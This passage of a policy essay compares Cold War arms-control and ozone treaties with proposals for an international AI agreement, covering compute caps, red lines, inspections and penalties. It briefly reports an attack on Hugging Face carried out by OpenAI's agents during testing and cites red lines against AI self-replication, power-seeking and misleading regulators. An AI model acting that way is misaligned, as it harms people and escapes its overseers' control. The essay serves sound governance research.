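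The Limited Test Ban Treaty was a success for public health. France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. Some underground tests also leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) found that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided publicly criticizing each other over the leaks. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, another encyclopedia article, says that much of the public pressure for a complete ban faded once the visible explosions stopped. Governments negotiated a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

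### The Biological Weapons Convention (1972)

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons, and the United States had nuclear arms to deter an attack. Three years later the superpowers and many other countries signed a convention that forbids developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

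The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded the country's leaders that new genetic techniques promised much better weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work was hidden in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

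No mass movement formed against biological weapons as one had against nuclear fallout, and the American government hardly valued the weapons it agreed to give up. But Soviet leaders had learned from an expert how powerful biological weapons could be, which made them want more. They could cheat on the agreement because weapons plants and vaccine factories use much of the same equipment.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. Talks in Geneva collapsed after the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, according to an *Arms Control Today* article cited in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The Bush administration argued that inspections would expose American companies' secrets without catching cheats. The Soviet Union had made a similar objection in 1946, but the American one concerned commercial secrets. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for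 AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements since the Second World War that require verification, but only two major ones in all other fields of arms control.

### The nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty (1987)

By the early 1980s the superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Randall Forsberg, an American disarmament researcher, proposed a freeze, in which both would stop testing, making and deploying more. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a ballot on it. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the people of nearby Lawrence slowly die of radiation.

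Three days after the broadcast, American missiles began arriving in West Germany as planned, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on limiting such weapons. But in December 1987 President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. What each gave up was limited, since both still had enough long-range missiles, bombers and submarines to destroy the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

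Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that they pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer dates his change of tone towards Moscow to the next few months, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She attributes the change partly to the film, and also to a briefing on American war plans and a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials seem to have taken for preparations to attack.

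Other evidence suggests that the public mattered less. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces Reagan's hatred of the bomb back several decades, so the film may only have confirmed what he already thought. In the same diary entry, Reagan wrote that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent", and he always opposed a freeze. In November 1981, he had offered to abolish this class of missiles, before the largest American rallies but after huge ones in Europe. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

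Moscow did refuse, until Gorbachev came to power. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan limit missile defence research in return, and the two sides had a treaty within ten months. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet and Western scientists who met regularly helped change Soviet policy. If he is right, awareness mattered, but partly through private conversations with a few people in Moscow. The marches probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate, but they cannot explain why the Soviet government began to agree.

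### The Montreal Protocol (1987)

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, a family of gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays before their government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

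The main losers were a few chemical companies. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986. It had reason to think it could develop substitutes, and customers would pay more for them only if rules stopped its competitors from selling the cheaper gases.

Governments also gave one another economic reasons to join. Members would not trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 rich members paid for poor ones to convert their factories. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances covered. Scientists can find breaches by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

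The Montreal Protocol was unusually easy for the United States to accept. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the government expected Americans to gain about $3.6 trillion by 2165, largely because fewer would die of skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. In the two-state game, the United States would be a state that puts *C* above 150 and holds back whatever its rival does. Public concern helped to start the process, but the negotiators never had to ask the most powerful country for a real sacrifice.

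### Climate change, where awareness has not been enough

Sunstein compares these figures with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage, but the comparison helps explain why the United States led on ozone and refused to ratify Kyoto.

Governments signed a UN convention on climate change in 1992, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. Few people can be unaware of the problem. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for a study published in 2024, and 89% wanted their governments to do more. 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would do the same.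 Concern about the climate is widespread, but it has not become common knowledge because people underestimate how many others share it.

Fossil fuels were also much harder to replace than CFCs, and the companies and countries that sell them are far larger than DuPont. Fast progress has usually followed a fall in the price of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. This fits the ozone case, in which companies accepted limits once they had substitutes to sell.

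### What the successes have in common

| Case | Could others see a breach? | Did the leading powers have much to lose? | Was the public alarmed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Only with intrusive inspections | Yes | Yes | No agreement |
| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Little | Yes | Members stopped testing in the open |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Little, in American eyes | Hardly | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
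| INF Treaty | Yes, with inspectors | Some | Yes | Both sides destroyed their missiles |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Little | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
| Climate treaties | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Weak pledges and rising emissions |

In the three successes, breaches were visible and countries could tolerate what they had to give up. The Biological Weapons Convention required the Americans to give up little, but nobody could see who was breaking it. Countries can estimate each other's carbon emissions fairly well, but cutting them is expensive. The Baruch Plan would have required countries to give up a lot, and compliance would have been hard to check.

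The public was alarmed in five of the six cases, including all three successes, as we would expect if awareness were necessary but not sufficient for success. The alarm was also about harm that people could picture, such as strontium in a child's teeth or skin cancer, and there was an obvious thing for governments to stop. Americans worried about AI, however, name many different dangers, and no single measure would address them all.

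Six cases cannot establish a cause, however, because several explanations fit so few cases equally well. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving before both the test ban and the INF Treaty, for example, which might explain the two treaties without public pressure. A sacrifice may also seem "small" only because someone agreed to make it. These are also famous cases that people choose because they illustrate something, and a different choice could weaken the pattern. The SALT agreement of 1972, in which the superpowers capped their long-range missiles, had no mass movement behind it on the scale of the freeze.

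SALT and the test ban suggest different outcomes for a modest first agreement on AI. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says that the SALT agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but paved the way for treaties that went further. The test ban suggests that a partial agreement can instead remove the part of a problem that people notice and leave the rest. The outcome may depend on whether the danger stays visible after the first agreement, since missiles were as frightening after SALT as before, while nuclear tests were easy to forget once they moved underground.

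### How far AI differs

Specialists still look to nuclear history first for lessons about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable where experts discussed these lessons. But Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy.

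AI differs from nuclear technology in its commercial value. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of the bomb. AI has uses across the whole economy, so a government that restricts it gives up growth as well as military power. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out, however, that nuclear technology never had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses either. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line was, and countries settled on the rules they could accept instead of the most foolproof ones. CFCs were also a valuable civilian product, but refrigerators work about as well with other gases. A company or an army that wants the best AI model would find a weaker one a poor substitute.

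A second difference is that private companies build frontier AI, while governments owned the missiles they gave up. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a treaty can still work, because governments agreed on limits and then imposed them on private firms. It probably helped that there were few large producers of CFCs and that the biggest, DuPont, expected to do well under the new rules. The AI industry has few leading firms too, and some of them say they want limits that bind everyone. But unlike DuPont in 1986, none of them has a safer product that would earn as much.

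Speed is a more serious problem. The test ban came nine years after fallout hit the fishing boat, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning. If American companies lead China by only a few months, a treaty that took nine years would cover obsolete technology. Some of this delay was political, though, since Kennedy's and Khrushchev's negotiators needed only 12 days once both leaders wanted a result. Governments can also design an agreement to be tightened later. Within three years of signing the Montreal Protocol, they went from agreeing to halve the main CFCs to agreeing to eliminate them. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a crisis can make radical proposals acceptable for a short time, which is a reason to work out the details before one happens.

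Horowitz and Kahn emphasize most that people can copy software. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, so the countries that control these materials can shut others out. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Smugglers have reportedly taken many of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Hatz cites several writers who reply that chips are at least physical objects made by a small number of companies. Baker, for example, argues that checks on chips could reduce the problem to a size nuclear inspectors have handled before, if people develop the methods in time.

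This reply works better before a model exists than afterwards. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up, but they can't confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. An AI agreement might therefore have to resemble the test ban, which forbids an activity, more than the INF Treaty, which eliminated a stock of weapons. But a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is visible from far away, while The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

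Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before ozone loss had caused a disaster, acting on a forecast of cancers that would mostly appear decades later. Some writers point out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima either. The danger is theoretical to most people, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody. But governments trusted the ozone forecast partly because scientists broadly agreed about the chemistry, whereas AI researchers still disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI.

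Extra nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it is sure that it could retaliate after an attack, and nobody has found a similar point for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe mention this difference only briefly, but it may be the hardest one to answer. Reagan and Gorbachev could scrap 2,692 missiles because both had far more weapons than they needed to retaliate. With AI, Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. A government that believed this would give up far more than Reagan did by agreeing to limits, unless it also doubted that it could control what it built.

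## What would an agreement have to contain?

An agreement on AI would need to specify what it limits, at what threshold, who must join, who decides, what members gain, what happens if a member cheats, and how to change the rules as the technology develops. Most proposals have concentrated on the limits, but the other terms matter as much. In 1946, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons, but they could not agree on vetoes, inspections and who would disarm first.

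### Amodei's four levels

The last step of the plan that Amodei published in September 2026 is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all with China. He divides it into four levels:

1. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as AI help with biological weapons.
2. Common tests of frontier models before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.
3. A cap on the speed of recursive self-improvement.
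4. A full global pause.

According to 凤凰网's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), only the third level begins to touch the core of the problem.

Governments have already outlawed biological weapons, so a ban at the first level would mainly bind developers, who would have to stop their models from helping anyone make them. This could burden China more than it seems to, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by training it a little further, so a strict ban would limit what Chinese companies could publish.

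Tests before release would show both governments what new models can do. But they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out while the company was still testing them. A country could also submit every public model for testing and keep a stronger one for its own use.

Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a speed limit before Amodei's essay did. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed capping the yearly growth of frontier capability. Amodei bases his version on the SALT agreement, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas the third level needs a "speedometer nobody has built". Governments could instead limit inputs, such as the computing power that companies give to AI systems doing research, though Amodei concedes that companies might game such limits. In a CBS interview reported by 龙 in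 *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he also suggested that outside inspectors could help set the limit by saying how fast a pace they can keep up with. That would tie the limit to how well people understand the systems, but Washington and Beijing would both have to trust the inspectors.

Anthropic discussed a full pause in June 2026. Fudan University describes Anthropic's version as one that leading laboratories in several countries would start together under effective verification. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

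He also wants the United States to keep its export controls, and thinks that widening its lead over China in the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later. But he thinks the internet takeover he fears could come within six to twelve months. If he is right about both, the best time to negotiate the higher levels will come years after the danger they are meant to prevent.

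### Red lines and outright bans

A red line bans a particular AI behavior or use, whatever the size of the system. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm, or greatly help people design weapons of mass destruction. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

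These lines are easy to support because few governments would defend what they forbid, but they are hard to apply to real cases. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have crossed the line on cyberattacks, because it did so little economic damage. A company whose staff approved every step could automate most of its research without crossing the line on self-improvement. The Beijing signatories addressed some of this difficulty by proposing that developers be required to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. They also wanted governments to register large training runs, but neither measure would define how much harm is "serious".

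In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he co-wrote, proposed preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, so the proposal would also ban systems that might lead to it, such as AI that improves other AI or can break out of the computers it runs on.

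Amodei told CBS that a complete ban was the wrong direction because the world would never get the medical breakthroughs that AI could bring. Miotti argued in a 2023 paper with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could continue to flourish under a ban. Narrow systems have already helped medical research, for example by predicting the shapes of proteins. It is unknown whether they could deliver most of the cures Amodei hopes for, and how much the world would lose from a long ban depends heavily on the answer.

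### Limits on computing power

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have written a halt out as a draft treaty with figures. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model:

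| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Post-training, in which developers refine a model after its main training, has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The cap on main training, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a twentieth of that, so it would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, though people could keep using the AI applications they already have.

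Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer got 40% of that speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one hidden cluster just below the limit would not be much of a threat. A hundred such clusters working together, though, would need only 18 days.

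Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would presumably cover research into better ways to train one model across many scattered computing clusters. This is probably the most contentious part of the draft, because researchers can develop ideas with just a notebook, and governments would have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to pursue.

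A cap on training compute would not stay effective for long unless it were lowered as methods improved. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, after three years a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to reach performance that would have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁵ at the start, slightly more than GPT-4 used. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the three-year gain could be from sixfold to almost 150-fold.

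The November 2025 paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. It says the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warns that progress in AI could make it less effective. Developers have since released stronger open-weight models, and no treaty can retrieve all the copies.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much simpler limit, a cap on how many gigawatts of additional data centres the United States and China could each build. This measure is coarse because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. But the proposal argues that recursive self-improvement depends so heavily on huge additions of capacity that even a crude cap would delay it significantly.

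The two countries would still have to agree on their shares. The United States now has about five times as much AI computing power as China. If each could add as much as China has today, the ratio would fall to three to one, while if each could grow by the same percentage, it would stay at five to one. Washington would probably prefer equal percentage growth, and Beijing equal additions.

### Duties that begin later

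Governments that disagree about how close the danger is may still be able to agree on what to do if it arrives. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a treaty of this kind in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would impose new duties only on developers who exceeded a compute threshold. They would have to pass audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

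A treaty that requires a pause only if audits call for one could attract governments that disagree about how likely that is. Suppose a country would lose 20 units of benefit from a pause. If its government sees a 10% chance that the audits will lead to one, it expects to lose only 2 units by signing. Another government may put the chance at 80% and sign because it is worried about the danger. Chinese officials who consider the loss of control over AI an abstract concern might therefore have less reason to refuse this treaty than an immediate halt.

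The sceptical government would discover how much it had agreed to give up only when an audit went badly. AI would be more valuable by then, and the government could dispute the result or withdraw. Developers might also make something dangerous below the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues address this with a structure that can change as research advances. It is harder to stop a government from disputing an audit or withdrawing, although it would find it more awkward to reject auditors it had worked with for years than to refuse a new demand from a rival.

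### What a narrow ban leaves running

The proposals differ in how much of the race they would leave and in what a cheating country would need to conceal:

| What the agreement limits | What could continue | What a cheat would have to hide |
|---|---|---|
| AI help with biological weapons | The whole race | A small laboratory and its use of a model |
| Release of untested models | Development and secret use | A model it never released |
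| Speed of self-improvement | The race, more slowly | How much research its AI systems do |
| New data centres | Better methods on existing machines | A very large building and its power supply |
| Dangerous models, after an audit | Everything the auditors pass | A training run or an alarming result |
| Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Use of existing AI and small models | A few racks of chips, or a research team |

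A government gives up little by joining a narrow ban, and in most cases its rivals lose little if it cheats. Under a halt, though, a lone cheat would have no competition. If everyone else stopped for five years, a secret project working at a fifth of today's speed would end up a year ahead. The longer a halt lasted, the more damage an undetected cheat could do.

One advantage of a halt is that violations would be easier to recognize. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors who found a huge cluster training a new model would know that somebody had broken the rules, whereas under a speed limit they would have to work out whether the training was too fast. The most ambitious agreement might therefore have the clearest rules, even though it would need the most thorough inspections.

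### Who would join, and why

Authors disagree about which countries to bring in first. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says an earlier Amodei essay mainly envisaged an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？* reports that in his September plan, Amodei sought China's cooperation but warned against naivety, because AI might let China dominate the world if it broke a deal while democracies held back.

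The *Global Times* answered that shutting out China and its companies would raise the risk of losing control and so make pacing pointless. The newspaper has an obvious national interest, but its argument is sound about recursive self-improvement, because a limit that left out the second-largest AI power would not stop that power's systems from improving themselves.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules and extending them abroad later, although the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Its reason for starting with American rules is that they would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to exploit. If so, the United States could begin without waiting for China. But China would then have less reason to make concessions, because it would already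 have the American restraint that a treaty was supposed to secure.

Countries that trail in AI also need a reason to join. The New Indian Express notes that every instrument Amodei would use to slow China would also slow India, which it ranks third. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol paid poor members to convert their factories. An AI agreement could offer cheap access to approved models, computing time for universities or a share of the profits. Letting members use a model over the internet would be safer than giving them its weights, which no one could take back if a member left the agreement.

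The most obvious reward for China would be advanced chips, but Amodei would withhold them. His plan offers China greater safety and an American slowdown, but the slowdown would be designed to preserve the American lead. A chip offer tied to inspections might persuade China to join, but it would also strengthen China if the agreement later collapsed. Nobody has yet found terms that would give China enough reason to join without that risk.

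### Who decides

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Every leading company has a similar conflict of interest, which is a good reason for the companies to supply evidence and for someone else to make the decisions.

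*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) compares several possible bodies by function. A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would establish what researchers know about the risks. It would be especially useful if it could narrow the disagreement about where the danger begins, since the students in the threshold experiments failed when they did not know where the threshold was. The climate panel takes years to produce each major assessment, which is too slow for AI, but an AI panel could work faster. Bengio's International AI Safety Report, partly inspired by the climate panel's work, has appeared about once a year since 2025.

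An inspectorate would check compliance. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman and his colleagues cited in 2023. Its inspectors examine nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept some inspections voluntarily, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to. An AI inspectorate would instead have to concentrate on the most advanced countries, which have the most secrets to protect.

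Other authors want a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. A modest version would pool researchers and computing power for safety work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a much stronger version, in which one highly secure multinational laboratory would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI and member states would share the benefits. Its security would make it very different from CERN. This arrangement would end the race between laboratories, but governments might fight over control of the remaining one. The three authors do not try to show that governments could be persuaded to accept it.

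*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether each country regulates its AI developers properly, leaving governments to deal with individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to them. In aviation, an international organisation similarly audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Certifying countries would take fewer international inspectors than checking companies directly, and the trade restrictions would give countries an economic reason to join. However, the system would not cover military AI, and members might depend too much on trade with the United States and China to refuse their goods.

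### What happens after a breach

The two-state game shows roughly how large a penalty would have to be. When the prize is 10 and C, the cost of a catastrophe, is 50, a state gets 4 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone. It gains 1 by cheating, so a penalty above 1 would deter it if the other side were certain to notice. If the chance of detection were only 25%, the penalty would have to exceed 4. With a prize of 20 and C at 100, the gain from cheating is 6, and the penalty would have to exceed 24 at the same chance of detection. Losing a benefit of membership would deter cheating as much as a fine of the same value, so rewards and sanctions can partly replace each other.

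This arithmetic holds only if the penalty comes in time. Trade sanctions usually take years to hurt, and a state that secretly built superintelligence might no longer care about them. Members could cut off chip supplies more quickly, but that would not affect the chips a cheating state already had.

Members could not rely on the UN Security Council to punish the United States or China, the states that matter most, because each can veto its decisions. If one of them cheated, the other's main response would be to start racing again. That threat may be enough to deter cheating in an assurance game, where neither wants to be the first to restart the race.

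The MIRI draft goes much further. Members would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions, but as a last resort they could sabotage a project trying to build superintelligence or destroy its hardware by military force. Between nuclear powers, such an attack could start the kind of disaster the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft's justification is that a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten everyone, including the people who built it.

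Countries would also need laws against cheating by their own citizens and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalize what it prohibits. Such laws for AI might be severe. The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to 龙.

### Changing the terms and ending them

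An AI agreement would need a way to change its rules without a new treaty each time, or they would soon be out of date. The Montreal Protocol allows its members to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change then binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical body lower the compute threshold as methods improve, but require governments to ratify any new kind of ban.

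Governments might hesitate to give that body so much power, because a small change in a threshold could shut down a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. The New Indian Express warns that requiring a certificate for each new level of capability would freeze the ranking of companies when the rule took effect. Cheaper audits for newcomers might help, but making the tests easier would let through the models they were meant to stop.

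An agreement would also need a procedure for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. Someone would have to judge when that was true, or when the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, scientific consensus and public support, had been met. Requiring every member's consent would let one government keep the halt in force forever, while a majority vote could expose countries that still thought superintelligence unsafe to that risk.

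## Could each side check that the other complied?

Rival states often spend heavily on arms even when an agreed limit would leave both better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency–security trade-off in inspections. An inspection must show enough to prove that a country is complying, but it may also show where the country is weak, and the inspecting country may then gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement.

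In their mathematical model, monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of openness. It also must not give the other side too great a military advantage, which sets a maximum. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The minimum rises if a country could arm quickly, if the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power, or if they look like civilian goods. The maximum falls if the country keeps other secrets in the places inspectors need to visit.

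For example, producing plutonium or enriched uranium takes a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without entering military bases. Turning the material into a warhead is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many different bases, so inspectors would need to see far more to verify a ban on that step alone.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied accounted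 for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce one. Unwillingness to negotiate is hard to separate from doubts about verification, since a government that expects inspections to fail has little reason to start talking.

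In the model, a deal would also always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state whose rival began to arm would find out at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. Nuclear inspections could never come close to revealing so little, because inspectors had to walk through the buildings. AI inspections might, because a computer can examine secret data and report only "pass" or "fail".

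### What a data centre would give away

AI meets most of the conditions for a severe trade-off. It may advance quickly, and superintelligence could shift the balance of power more than any earlier weapon. The same chips can train a model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to curb an expensive military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses.

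AI secrets are also unusually easy to carry away. Inspecting a missile doesn't let an inspector take it, but access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) could let an inspector copy a system that took years and perhaps billions of dollars to build. A data centre may also hold customers' private data and the developer's best research.

Armed forces also worry that inspectors would learn where their chips are. This need not prevent a deal, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting military AI chips in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container before it was sealed. Its owner could then take it anywhere, while sensors inside kept reporting whether anyone had opened it. The paper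 calls this idea highly speculative. Its simpler advice is to keep AI data centres away from other military secrets.

### Why most proposals count compute

Developers build models from data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies make. Electricity is physical too, but it has so many uses that accounting for it would be much more intrusive. This is why both the MIRI draft and the conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* set their thresholds in compute. The number of chips is also limited, so each one that inspectors account for leaves fewer for a hidden project.

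A side checking for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the estimate for GPT-4, would be looking for a specialised site with a major power supply. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. In practice, an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the larger run would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. The smaller run would need about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt.

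Detecting even the larger run would require careful accounting of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors lost track of 1% of two million chips, the missing 20,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days.

Better algorithms make this harder every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in about four years. If it falls sixfold, that will take about two and a half. The number of H100s needed to reach the same capability in 90 days would fall like this:

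| Years from now | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Compute needed falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 |

The threefold rate is close to the central estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than the top of their range, but AI systems that do research might raise it. Newer chips would reduce the numbers further.

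Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At these rates, a capability that needs 32,000 chips today would fall below that scale in two or three years. They accept that nobody can keep a given capability out of reach for ever, but they think verification would give governments time to understand each new capability and build defences before it spreads. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or expensive experiments with new algorithms.

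The problem is worse for a halt than for an agreement that only monitors the most advanced projects. If development continues, those projects will probably still need a great many chips, so inspectors can keep watching the largest sites. A halt forbids a fixed level of capability, which becomes easier to reach in secret as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft would therefore also ban research on better algorithms, but research is much harder to monitor than chips.

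### What inspectors would have to establish

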